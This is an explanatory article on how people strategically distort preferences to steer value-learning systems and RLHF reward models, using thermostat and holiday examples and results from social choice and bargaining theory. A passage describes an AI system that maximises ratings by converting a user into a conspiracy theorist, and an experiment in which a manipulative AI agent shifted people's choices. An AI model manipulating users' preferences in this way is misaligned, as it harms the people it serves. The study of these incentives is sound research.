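# Strategic preference manipulation by humans as a threat to value learning

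## Learning preferences from people who can distort them

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how to infer what people want from their reports, ratings or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. Anyone who knows or guesses that a system will act on their preferences has a reason to influence what it learns. They can overstate a preference, train themselves into a new one, or arrange their affairs so that some outcomes become unacceptable to them. The term "strategic preference manipulation" covers all these tactics. The problem is much older than AI, and voting theorists and bargaining researchers had worked on it for decades before anyone trained a language model on human ratings.

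### Reports, comparisons and choices

The most direct evidence of a preference is a report. For example, a resident tells a heating assistant "I like it at 23 degrees", and the assistant stores the number. A pairwise comparison demands less of people, since they only have to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Observed choices demand nothing extra. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) used records from about 27,000 smart thermostats and assumed that if someone changed the temperature by hand, the old setting had been uncomfortable and the new one was comfortable.

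Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put all of these on one footing. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. A person who gives an instruction could have given a different one, and a person who switches a robot off could have let it run. The learner then supposes that people pick better options more often. If $r(c)$ is how much the person values option $c$, the probability of picking it is

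$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. The learner runs this formula backwards. Having seen a choice, it raises its estimate of every $r$ that would have made the choice likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, applies the same idea to comparisons. People called labelers compare pairs of outputs. Developers fit a reward model, which scores each output to predict the labelers' choices, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs without straying too far from its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model. It is the formula above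 with two options and $\beta$ fixed at 1, so only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 1 means that labelers should prefer the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Users can supply training data too, not just paid labelers. In July 2026, OpenAI listed information from users, human trainers and researchers among the data behind its GPT-5.6 model.

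These methods assume that the data are honest, if noisy. They use $\beta$ to allow for mistakes, but assume that the mistakes do not depend on what the person stands to gain from the learner's conclusion. Researchers seldom state this assumption. Zhang, Lam and Wang (2014), in *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings*, found that every scheme they examined for letting occupants vote on the temperature had a hidden assumption that "the occupants are trustworthy".

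The assumption that people won't distort their preferences is easy to defend when there is only one user. Theorists model this case as an assistance game, in which an AI system acts for someone whose goals it must infer from their behavior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version played in rounds. In each round, the human sees their own preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and then acts too. Both then receive the same reward, so the human gains nothing by misleading the assistant, and the hard part is communicating the preference.

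The argument fails when the robot serves more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that acts for several people and maximises some combination of their rewards, while each person cares only about their own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and a person may do better by misrepresenting their preferences to the robot.

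### Whose units?

A system usually needs numbers to combine several people's preferences. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. When the numbers also describe how the person weighs risks, the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful, but the zero point and the unit are still arbitrary. For example, multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten and adding five would not change any of the choices they predict for her.

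That freedom is harmless until someone adds Ana's numbers to Ben's. Suppose Ana assigns 1 to a house at 23 degrees and 0 to a house at 25, and Ben assigns the reverse. The totals tie. Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change how he behaves, but it makes 25 degrees win. No observation of either person could show which version of Ben's scale is the right one to add to Ana's.

The formula for noisy choice has the same gap. It contains only the product $\beta r$, so doubling every value of $r$ and halving $\beta$ doesn't change the predictions. Someone who always picks 23 over 25 may care intensely or may just be careful. Setting $\beta$ to 1 for everyone is a convention that treats everyone as equally noisy. Fickinger and colleagues use a more explicit convention, setting each person's total utility across all the options to 1.

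In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) address an old complaint by the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's units of utility. Caradonna and Raines propose using a good as the common unit if $t$ more units of it always raise each person's utility by $t$. Money is such a good in simple economic models, but one does not always exist. Where several exist, the group's ranking of outcomes will generally depend on which one the planner picks, and preferences alone cannot determine that choice.

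Doing without strength of preference has a price too. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) restates the theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved for rules that see only each person's ranking of three or more options. No such rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
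- No single person dictates the result.

Amartya Sen later showed that comparing welfare between people can avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Designers therefore have a reason to weigh preferences by strength, but doing so gives people a reason to overstate how strong theirs are.

An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one decision or one model. Any system that serves more than one person has such a rule, whether or not anyone chose it. In Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, for example, an assistant that plans a family holiday can book only one trip. RLHF has an aggregation rule too. Its developers tend to treat disagreement among labelers as noise around a shared truth, but Halpern and colleagues show that when labelers really differ, a flexible enough reward model trained on unlimited data ranks outputs by how often labelers across the whole population prefer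 them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours outputs nearly everyone finds acceptable over outputs that some people love and others hate.

### Three ways to move a thermostat

Shared heating is a good running example because people already argue about it. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* and listed personalization versus negotiation among housemates as one of four basic tensions in the field. Suppose three housemates have an assistant that sets a single temperature for the house. Ana's ideal is 23 degrees, Ben's is 25 and Chloe's is 26, and each is less happy the further the house is from their ideal. (The numbers come from Zhang and colleagues' example of people in a shared building.) The assistant asks for everyone's ideal and takes the average.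 If all three answer truthfully, it sets the house to about 24.7 degrees, which Ana finds too warm.

The easiest way for Ana to change the result is to say 21. The average drops to 24, which is one degree from what Ana wants instead of nearly two. This is exaggeration, which means reporting or displaying a preference you don't hold in order to change the outcome. If the assistant learned from behaviour, Ana could exaggerate by turning the dial down to 21 whenever it was watching and putting on a jumper to keep warm.

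A slower method is for Ana to come to prefer 21. Ana spends the autumn sleeping with the window open and taking cold showers, only to win the argument about the thermostat, and by December really does like the house best at 21. The report is now honest, and the average is again 24. Ana has a cultivated preference, one that a person sincerely holds but acquired on purpose because holding it brings an advantage. A housemate who came to like the cold by growing up in Tromsø would report the same 21, but that preference would not be cultivated because it was not acquired for an advantage. The house is now one degree from Ana's old preference instead of 1.7, but three degrees from the new one, so whether the scheme left Ana better off depends on which preference is used to judge it.

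Ana can also change the stakes without misreporting her preferences or changing her tastes. Suppose she agrees to look after a friend's mountain orchids, which die above 24 degrees, and signs a promise to pay £300 if they do. An assistant that tries to spare its users serious losses will now keep the house at 24. This is a commitment, a step that makes it harder or impossible for a person to accept certain outcomes later. Ana can tell the assistant about the orchids honestly, because the loss would be real even though she deliberately exposed herself to it.

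All three routes end at 24 degrees, but they differ in how easily the assistant can detect them. A perfect lie detector would catch only the exaggeration. Exaggeration and cultivation give the assistant the same number, and the difference between them is in Ana's mind. The commitment is the easiest to detect because the orchids are in the hall, but detecting it does not settle whether the assistant should honour it.

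A person may also try to bind an AI assistant's future behavior when no other user is competing for its help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction is binding only if the assistant is willing to disobey the second. Honesty is therefore safe in the one-person case only while the person's preferences stay the same.

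### Two neighbouring problems

Rating errors are a more familiar problem with human data than deliberate distortion. Labelers get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong box. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of bad labels in public preference datasets at 1.4% to 47.8%. The highest estimate is close to what random labeling would produce, so it probably includes a lot of honest disagreement as well as error.

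Some of this error is random and averages out as labels accumulate, but some is systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. In two datasets, they found that labelers' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. When they dropped the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

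Exaggeration differs from both random and lopsided error because people exaggerate in response to the rule. A tired labeler who learns that nobody will use the ratings still makes mistakes, but Ana would lose her reason to say 21 if she learned the same about her answer. Collecting more data will not correct exaggeration if everyone who supplies the data has the same incentive. Exaggeration can also be hard to distinguish from honest error in the recorded data. The thermostat study cites earlier findings that about 30% of occupants think a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the room faster. Someone who believes this and turns the dial to 28 to reach 23 sooner leaves the same record as someone who is exaggerating to shift an average. Discounting extreme settings as dishonest would therefore penalize many people who are only confused.

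In the other neighbouring problem, the influence runs from the AI system to its users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. Over any run of more than two steps, a system that maximises Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will convert him. Real people also seem open to this kind of influence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated their options before and after talking with an AI agent. In one group of decisions, 61% of those who talked with a manipulative agent shifted their ratings for the worse, compared with 28% of those who talked with a neutral one.

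Bob and Ana both end up with a preference that somebody produced for a purpose. Bob's system changed him to make him easier to satisfy, while Ana changed herself to get more out of the system. A limit on how far a system may shift its users' tastes would therefore protect Bob but do nothing about Ana's cold showers.

### Where the views part

There are five main views on how a preference-learning system should respond to people like Ana. The first is that designers should choose an aggregation rule that rewards honesty, as Zhang and colleagues do when they replace the average temperature with the median. The second is that the system should learn from choices in which people give something up, since it is easy to misstate a preference. The third is that the system should discount preferences people acquired for advantage, even if those preferences are now sincere. The fourth, opposing view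 is that a strategic preference is the person's own and has as good a claim as any other. The fifth is that all this gaming exploits a mistaken premise, namely that a stronger preference gives someone a greater claim on a shared outcome. Three questions divide these views. The first is whether people actually distort what they show to AI systems, or whether this is mostly a theorist's worry. The second is whether people come to hold preferences because they benefit from holding them, which would make Ana's December taste for the cold less unusual than it looks. The third is whether the system should serve the earlier self or the later one when someone has changed their own preferences or bound themselves to a choice.

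## Why distorted preferences pay

Ana could cool the house by saying 21 because the assistant took an average, and averages are easy to manipulate. A more careful rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then picks the option with the highest total. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

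The rescaling does block the crudest exaggeration, multiplying all your numbers by ten. Commenters saw that danger in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. One of them wrote under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) that if the AI simply added up raw utilities, people would have "a large incentive to become a utility monster", someone whose preferences are strong enough to swamp everybody else's. The 0-to-1 rule stops anyone from having more weight overall than anyone else, but people can still gain by changing the spacing between their numbers.

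### One trip for two people

Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, ask an assistant to book a single holiday for both of them. They can go to the Alps (A), to Madeira, which has mountains and sea (M), or to a beach resort (B). If there is no deal (N), they both stay at home. Their true utilities, already on the 0-to-1 scale, are:

| | A | M | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
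| Total | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0 |

If both are honest, they go to Madeira and get 0.8 each. Now suppose Ann claims 1, 0.3, 0 and 0, keeping her favourite at the top and lowering her scores for everything else. The totals become 1.4 for the Alps, 1.1 for Madeira and 1 for the beach, so the assistant books the Alps, which gives Ann 1 and Bob 0.4.

Bob can also exaggerate, in favour of the beach, by claiming 0, 0.3, 1 and 0. If Ann is honest, the assistant then chooses the beach. If both exaggerate, the Alps and the beach tie with a total of 1 each, while Madeira has 0.6. The assistant tosses a coin to break the tie, which gives Ann an expected true utility of 0.65 and Bob 0.7. In each cell below, Ann's result comes first.

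| | Bob is honest | Bob exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | M: 0.8, 0.8 | B: 0.3, 1 |
| Ann exaggerates | A: 1, 0.4 | A or B by coin toss: 0.65, 0.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ann does better by exaggerating whether Bob is honest (1 against 0.8) or exaggerates too (0.65 against 0.3), and the same is true for Bob. So both exaggerate. Because each hides how much they like Madeira, they lose it, and both end up worse off than if they had told the truth.

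The dilemma is this stark only because Ann and Bob each have just two answers to choose from. If Ann may report any numbers and expects Bob to exaggerate, her best move is to report 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, which gives her true value for Madeira and misstates only the beach. Madeira then wins with 1.1, and Bob cannot improve on that by changing his own report. Two well-chosen lies can therefore lead to the same outcome as honesty. But if Bob is honest, Ann has to put Madeira below 0.6 to get the Alps. The best lie depends on what the other person reports, and a liar who guesses wrong can end up worse off.

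When reports are averaged, people can gain by exaggerating. *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models several parties who each want to pull a weighted average towards their own target. If the targets all differ, then in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, all but at most one of the parties exaggerate as far as the scale allows. Suppose the thermostat in the earlier example accepts numbers from 18 to 30 and averages them. Ana, who wants 23, says 18. Chloe, who wants 26, says 30. Ben, who wants 25, has to say 27 to get it. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who supply data for aligning AI could have the same motive to submit examples that misrepresent their values. Their result describes what fully strategic people would do, and actual labelers may behave differently.

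### Changing the preference instead of the report

Suppose Ann dislikes lying. She spends the spring reading climbing memoirs and dwelling on sunburn until she really values the four options at 1, 0.3, 0 and 0. Then she answers the assistant's questions truthfully.

Write $u$ for the utilities Ann started with, $u'$ for the new ones and $v$ for Bob's report. Let $f$ be the rule, so that $f(u,v)$ is the trip the assistant books when Ann reports $u$ and Bob reports $v$. Lying pays when

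$$u(f(u',v)) > u(f(u,v))$$

If Ann has instead cultivated $u'$ and reports it honestly, the assistant receives the same numbers and books the same trip, $f(u',v)$. Judged by her winter preferences, she gains $u(f(u',v)) - u(f(u,v))$, or 0.2, the same as she would have gained by lying. By that measure, cultivating a preference has the same effect as misreporting one, but doesn't require a lie. It does take more effort, since Ann had to give up a spring to do it and a lie takes a few seconds.

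The designer has two obvious defences, but only the first removes the incentive for people to change their own preferences. It is a strategyproof rule, under which misreporting never gets anyone an outcome that is better by their true preferences: $u(f(u,v)) \geq u(f(u',v))$ for every $u$, $u'$ and $v$. The inequality holds whether Ann adopts $u'$ or only pretends to, so the rule removes the motive for cultivating $u'$ as well as the motive for lying. The other defence is to keep the manipulable rule and add a lie detector. Ann must then report the preferences she holds, but she can still get $f(u',v)$ by changing them to $u'$. Lie detection makes the gain harder to reach, and it favours people with the time and self-control to change their own preferences.

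The comparisons so far use Ann's original preferences. If the result is judged by her later preferences instead, a strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee that she gains nothing by changing. For example, tossing a coin and booking the winner's favourite is strategyproof, so the original Ann has nothing to gain by changing. But if she trains herself to love the beach as much as the Alps, the later Ann gets 1 whichever way the coin falls. It is hard even to say what it would mean for her to be better off than the earlier Ann, who could expect 0.65, because the two Anns' utilities have no more of a common unit than Ann's and Bob's do.

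The cultivation problem came up when Stuart Armstrong tried to make CEV more concrete. His model in *CEV-inspired models* (Armstrong, 2011) adds up utilities on nearly the same scale as the holiday example. A person scores 1 if the AI does exactly what they want and 0 if it works entirely against them. A commenter objected that this is unstable, because people who expect an AI to analyse them this way have an incentive to flatten the ends of their utility functions, leaving more of the scale for the outcomes they are likely to get.

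Adding an option shows how flattening works. Say the friends could also charter a yacht, which Ann would value four times as much as the Alps and which would make Bob seasick (0 for him). The yacht now scores 1 for Ann, and her other scores shrink to a quarter of what they were: 0.25 for the Alps, 0.2 for Madeira and 0.075 for the beach. The beach wins with a total of 1.075, just ahead of the yacht and Madeira on 1 each. If Ann could make herself want the yacht no more than the Alps, her scores for the other three trips would return to 1, 0.8 and 0.3, and Madeira would win easily. She would gain because she prefers Madeira to the beach, and the assistant wasn't going to choose the yacht anyway.

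The bottom of the scale has the same flaw. Another commenter pointed out that if Alice and Bob both like cookies but Bob also hates being whipped, the model gives Alice more cookies, even if nobody ever uses a whip. Armstrong replied that the AI could first discard every option that is not Pareto efficient, meaning any option for which there is an alternative that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This would remove the whips but not the yacht, which would stay because it is Ann's favourite.

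In the original holiday example, Armstrong's repair also stops Ann's first lie. Once the assistant discards N and rescales both people's scores over the remaining three trips, understating how much she likes Madeira and the beach gets Ann only a tie between the Alps and the beach. But she can tell a stranger lie, that she would most like to stay at home, with the Alps close behind at 0.9 and the other trips at 0. This puts N back on the list as her supposed favourite, which raises Bob's score for the Alps from 0 back to 0.4, and the Alps win with a total of 1.3.

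### Efficiency against honesty

In the discussion of his model, Armstrong argued that patching the rule in this way would never succeed, because no rule can be both Pareto efficient and stable against lying. His proof, *In the Pareto world liars prosper* (2011), needs only one further assumption, that the rule treats two people symmetrically if their positions are perfectly symmetrical.

The trick is to find two different situations that produce the same reports once somebody has lied. The two people are X and Y, and X's utility comes first in each pair of numbers below.

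| Option | True values, first situation | True values, second situation | Reports after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 5 | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If everyone is honest, symmetry and efficiency force the rule to choose option 3 in the first situation and option 5 in the second. In the first, suppose Y falsely claims that option 3 is worth only 0.4. In the second, suppose X overstates the values of options 3 and 4. Both lies produce the values in the last column, so the rule must then choose the same option in both situations.

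Given those reports, only two kinds of answer are efficient, and under each, one of the two lies benefits whoever told it. The rule may choose a lottery that gives some chance to option 2 and the rest to option 3. Y then gains in the first situation, because those options are really worth 1 and 0.95 to Y, and any mixture is worth more than the 0.95 Y would have got by being honest. Otherwise the rule chooses option 1, option 3, or a lottery between them. X then gains in the second situation, because those options are really worth at least 0.6 to X, who would have got 0.55 by being honest.

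The proof shows that lying helps in at least one situation, which is a much weaker claim than that it helps in most. Armstrong also agreed with a commenter that the liar needs to know the other person's utilities and the list of options. Someone who rates chatbot answers alongside thousands of strangers doesn't know the strangers' utilities or the options in any detail.

Armstrong gives an example of a way out, which is to drop efficiency and let the winner of a coin toss decide. This is random dictatorship with two people. In the holiday example it is worth 0.65 to Ann and 0.7 to Bob, the same as when both exaggerated, because the rule keeps them honest by giving up Madeira from the start. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a related result about voting rules.

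### Bargaining over the gains

Adding utilities is only one way to settle a conflict. The mathematician John Nash proposed treating it as a bargain. His solution starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and chooses the outcome $x$ that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

$$(u_1(x)-u_1(d))\,(u_2(x)-u_2(d))$$

Here $d$ is the disagreement point. Doubling all of Ann's numbers doubles every product but doesn't change which option has the largest, so the rule works without a common unit. In the holiday example, $d$ is staying at home, which is worth 0 to both. The products are 0.4 for the Alps, 0.64 for Madeira and 0.3 for the beach, so honest reports again lead to Madeira.

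Ann's earlier lie still works. When she claims values of 1, 0.3 and 0, the product for Madeira falls to 0.24 and the Alps win. Nash's own model also allows lotteries between options. There, the lie gets her the Alps with probability 5/6 and the beach otherwise, which is worth 0.88 to her, still better than 0.8.

Bargaining also lets Ann distort the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if the talks fail. Suppose she claims to have a solo walking holiday lined up, worth 0.7 to her. Her gain from the Alps is now 0.3 and her gain from Madeira only 0.1. Multiplied by Bob's gains, these give 0.12 for the Alps and 0.08 for Madeira, so the Alps win. She could get the same result without lying by arranging the walking holiday, or by threatening to make staying at home miserable for Bob. Someone who can do well without a deal gets more out of one, which is why a commenter on *CEV-inspired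 models* objected that simulated bargaining would favour the rich and powerful. Fixing the disagreement point from outside would stop Ann tampering with it, but she could still lie about the trips. Armstrong considered this case in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) and concluded that fixing the point doesn't prevent manipulation.

Distortion does less harm when people are dividing something up, and sometimes it makes the shares more equal. Say Ann and Bob are splitting £100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Bob values money in proportion to the amount. Ann is risk-averse and values a share $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, so a quarter of the money gives her half the value of the whole. Nash's solution maximises the product of their two values, $\sqrt{x}\,(1-x)$, which gives $x = 1/3$. Ann's risk aversion therefore costs her about £17 compared with an equal split. If she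 claims to value money in proportion too, the product becomes $x(1-x)$ and she gets £50.

Crawford and Varian analysed this kind of distortion in 1979. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises their result. Under Nash's rule, each person's best strategy, whatever the other does, is to claim the least risk-averse utility function that the rule will accept. When there is a single good to divide, both therefore make the same claim and get equal shares. Their claims then contain no information about their attitudes to risk, but few people would object to this loss, since honest claims would have penalised the more risk-averse person.

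The equal split depends on a rule that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. If Ann could claim that a share $x$ was worth $x^2$ to her, she would get two-thirds, Bob would respond by claiming $x^3$, and the exaggeration would have no natural stopping point. Kıbrıs interprets the rule as common knowledge that the parties are risk-averse. An AI system that collects ratings can't rely on such knowledge, though a form that accepts only scores from 1 to 7 sets a cruder limit on exaggeration.

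With several goods to divide, people can also lie about which ones they like, and no single lie is best against everything the other side might do. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that a good outcome is still possible. Suppose two people have equal budgets and prices are set so that everything sells. Each buys their favorite bundle they can afford, so neither would rather have the other's. Any such allocation, calculated from the true utilities, can also arise as an equilibrium when both people distort their preferences. This holds for Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel extended the result to any number of people under the 0-to-1 rule from the holiday example.

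In the equilibrium Kıbrıs describes, everyone claims to trade the goods off at exactly the market prices, so the reports are identical and reveal nothing about who likes what. Many divisions then tie, and people's real tastes matter only in breaking the tie. Ordinary users would be unlikely to reach this equilibrium. Holidays and thermostat settings also can't be divided into private bundles, because everyone gets the same trip and the same temperature. Kıbrıs studied a case like this, where people bargain over how much of a shared good to produce and who pays for it. A comparably fair outcome is again possible, but the paper also gives a two-person example in which an equilibrium leaves both people worse off than they need be. The reassuring results are therefore weakest for decisions like Ann and Bob's.

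### Refusing options in advance

Ann's remaining tactic is commitment. Suppose the trip needs both friends' consent, and Ann makes herself unable to accept anything but the Alps, perhaps by promising to pay her sister a large sum if Ann goes to Madeira or the resort. Bob must then choose between the Alps, worth 0.4 to him, and staying at home, worth 0, so he agrees to the Alps. Bob could commit to the beach in the same way, but if they both commit, they can't agree on any trip.

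| | Bob stays flexible | Bob binds himself |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays flexible | M: 0.8, 0.8 | B: 0.3, 1 |
| Ann binds herself | A: 1, 0.4 | N: 0, 0 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the table for exaggeration, but it changes the best reply. When a friend exaggerated, it was best to exaggerate back, but when a friend is already bound, it is best to give way, so each wants to bind first. Game theorists call this chicken. If Ann and Bob have to decide without seeing each other's choice, one equilibrium has both choosing at random, with Ann binding herself a third of the time and Bob two-fifths of the time. They then miss the holiday about 13% of the time, and on average Ann gets 0.6 and Bob 0.67, which is worse for both than the coin toss they reached by lying.

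The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He considers cases where many deals would suit both sides. Each side would accept less rather than lose the deal, and both know it. A side that can make itself unable to accept less breaks the deadlock in its own favour.

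Schelling's main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. True statements are easier to prove than false ones, so the buyer's best plan is to make the claim true. If the house is valuable because it is close to the buyer's business, the buyer could make the claim true by moving the business, but then the house really would be worth only $16,000 and the buyer would gain nothing. It works better for the buyer to make a bet, signing an enforceable agreement with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth, so the seller must either accept $16,000, in which case the buyer forfeits nothing, or lose the sale.

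The two schemes also show when cultivating a preference benefits you. Making a claim true helps only if you still get full value from the outcome it brings. Moving the business doesn't meet this condition, but Ann's spring spent reading climbing memoirs does, because she went off Madeira and the beach but enjoys the Alps as much as ever.

Schelling was clear that commitments are fragile, partly because the other side has to know about them. The seller might also find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, and Bob could try the same with Ann's sister. If the parties bargain by post, two binding letters may cross, and the sale fails. This is the bottom right cell of the table, and an assistant that collected everyone's conditions simultaneously would recreate the problem. A bargainer can even benefit from being hard to reach, because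 a commitment they cannot hear about cannot deter them from making their own.

In Schelling's real cases, committing to a position is hard to separate from cultivating a preference. Before wage talks, union leaders stir up their members until the leaders could not settle for less than they demand. Before international negotiations, governments make speeches that turn the public against concessions. The voters' anger may be sincere even though the government provoked it to win a negotiation. Schelling added that an observer can seldom tell whether a visible tactic is calculated, intuitive or accidental, and a system that learns from behaviour would have the same difficulty.

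Later theorists turned these ideas into formal models. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two players divide a prize, and each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a demand. If they commit to incompatible demands, the prize is destroyed; if both stay flexible, they divide it according to the status quo. When they play only once, neither commits to a moderate demand. Committing to your status quo share or less is worse than staying flexible for free. Once both players can rule out such modest demands, randomizing between demanding everything and staying flexible is better than committing to anything in between.

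Repetition can change this. If each division becomes the status quo for the next round, a player who gives way in one round also weakens their position in the next. Pei proves that when players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding exactly half in almost every round. The theorem does not show that players will settle on one of these equilibria, but it makes the outlook better for housemates who share an assistant for years than for two friends booking a single trip.

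Commitment can also benefit Ann under a strategyproof rule. Such a rule guarantees that she cannot do better by changing what she reports when the options are fixed, but binding herself changes which options can go ahead. Suppose the assistant uses the coin toss, which gives Ann no reason to lie, and she has promised her sister the money. If Ann wins the toss, she picks the Alps. If Bob wins, he also picks the Alps, because he knows that she will refuse Madeira and the beach. Her promise therefore raises her expected result from 0.65 to 1.

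## The view that rules should make honesty pay

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. A mechanism designer would change the rule so that Ana gains nothing by saying 21, instead of asking whether she is lying or has trained herself to like the cold.

Using the median gives no one a reason to lie about the thermostat. The assistant sorts everyone's ideal temperatures and picks the middle one, so with Ana at 23, Ben at 25 and Chloe at 26, it sets the house to 25. If Ana says 21, or even 18, Ben's number is still in the middle. She can change the result only by claiming to want more than 25, which would make the house even warmer. Chloe can change it only by claiming to want less than 25, which would make the house colder. Ben already has the temperature he wants.

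The median can even suit the household better than an average of honest reports. If discomfort is proportional to the distance from a person's ideal temperature, the housemates' distances add up to 3 degrees under the median and about 3.3 under the average.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Temperatures lie on a line, and each housemate likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. Without that structure, the prospects are much worse. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule must be a dictatorship if all of the following hold:

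- It picks a single winner without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.
- Nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

Dictatorship here means that one fixed person gets their favourite among the options that can win, whatever anybody else wants. Asking people for scores instead of rankings doesn't help, because Gibbard's proof covers any way of collecting their preferences.

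Designers can avoid the problem by dropping one of the conditions. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. If the rule can use chance, a coin toss between Ann's favourite trip and Bob's is strategyproof too. Designers can also drop the assumption that any ranking is possible. Suppose the assistant knows that everybody ranks trips along a line from mountains to sea, with Madeira in the middle, so that nobody likes Madeira least. It could then book the median of three trips: Ann's favourite, Bob's favourite and Madeira. If Ann names the Alps and Bob names the beach, they go to Madeira, which is worth 0.8 to each of them, and neither can do better by lying. If both name the Alps, they go to the Alps.

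This works only if people's preferences fit the line the assistant assumes. If someone loves mountains and beaches but hates Madeira, and their friend has named the beach, honestly naming the Alps would get them Madeira. They would do better to name the beach too.

### How one labeler can mislead a reward model

Chatbot answers don't lie on a line, and there are far more than two of them. The usual reward model also ranks outputs by the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out in 2023 that using that count can give labelers a reason to misreport their preferences.

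Suppose three labelers compare four answers to the same question. Two prefer them in the order A, B, C, D, and the third in the order B, A, C, D. An answer gets a point each time a labeler marks it as better than another, so honest labels give A 8 points and B 7. If the third labeler instead marks A as worse than C and D, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. The lie works because A's comparisons with C and D count as much towards its score as its comparison with B, even though all three labelers prefer A to C and D.

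Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse such lies in a setting with $k$ labelers, who each judge $n$ pairs of outputs that the developers have chosen in advance. Every output has known features $\phi$, such as length or accuracy, and labeler $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_i = \theta_i \cdot \phi$. An honest labeler follows the formula for noisy choice with the true weights $\theta_i$. A strategic labeler picks false weights and answers every question as somebody with those weights would. The developers want the model that gives labelers the highest average reward.

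When a method adds up labelers' estimated rewards, a single liar can do almost unlimited damage. In a version of the paper's example, nine labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1, and a tenth likes jokes. The chatbot can give either an accurate answer or an inaccurate one with a very faint joke and many semicolons. Nobody cares about semicolons, but the tenth labeler claims to, with a weight of 9. The semicolons then count for as much as accuracy does to the other nine combined, so adding slightly more of them makes the inaccurate answer win. The lie gets the tenth labeler a faint joke and deprives the other nine of everything they wanted.

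This attack is possible only because the liar is allowed to claim a weight nine times as large as anyone's real one. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range would block it, but that defence did not stop Ann's lie about the holiday.

The training method MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of whichever labeler gets least, but this doesn't prevent strategic misreporting either. In one of the paper's examples, the first output is worth 0.5 to both labelers, and the second is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. If both report honestly, the method chooses the first output. But the labeler who prefers the second can pretend to dislike a feature of the first so much that the whole output seems worthless to them. The method then chooses the second output because the first now appears to leave that labeler with nothing.

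### The price of ruling out every lie

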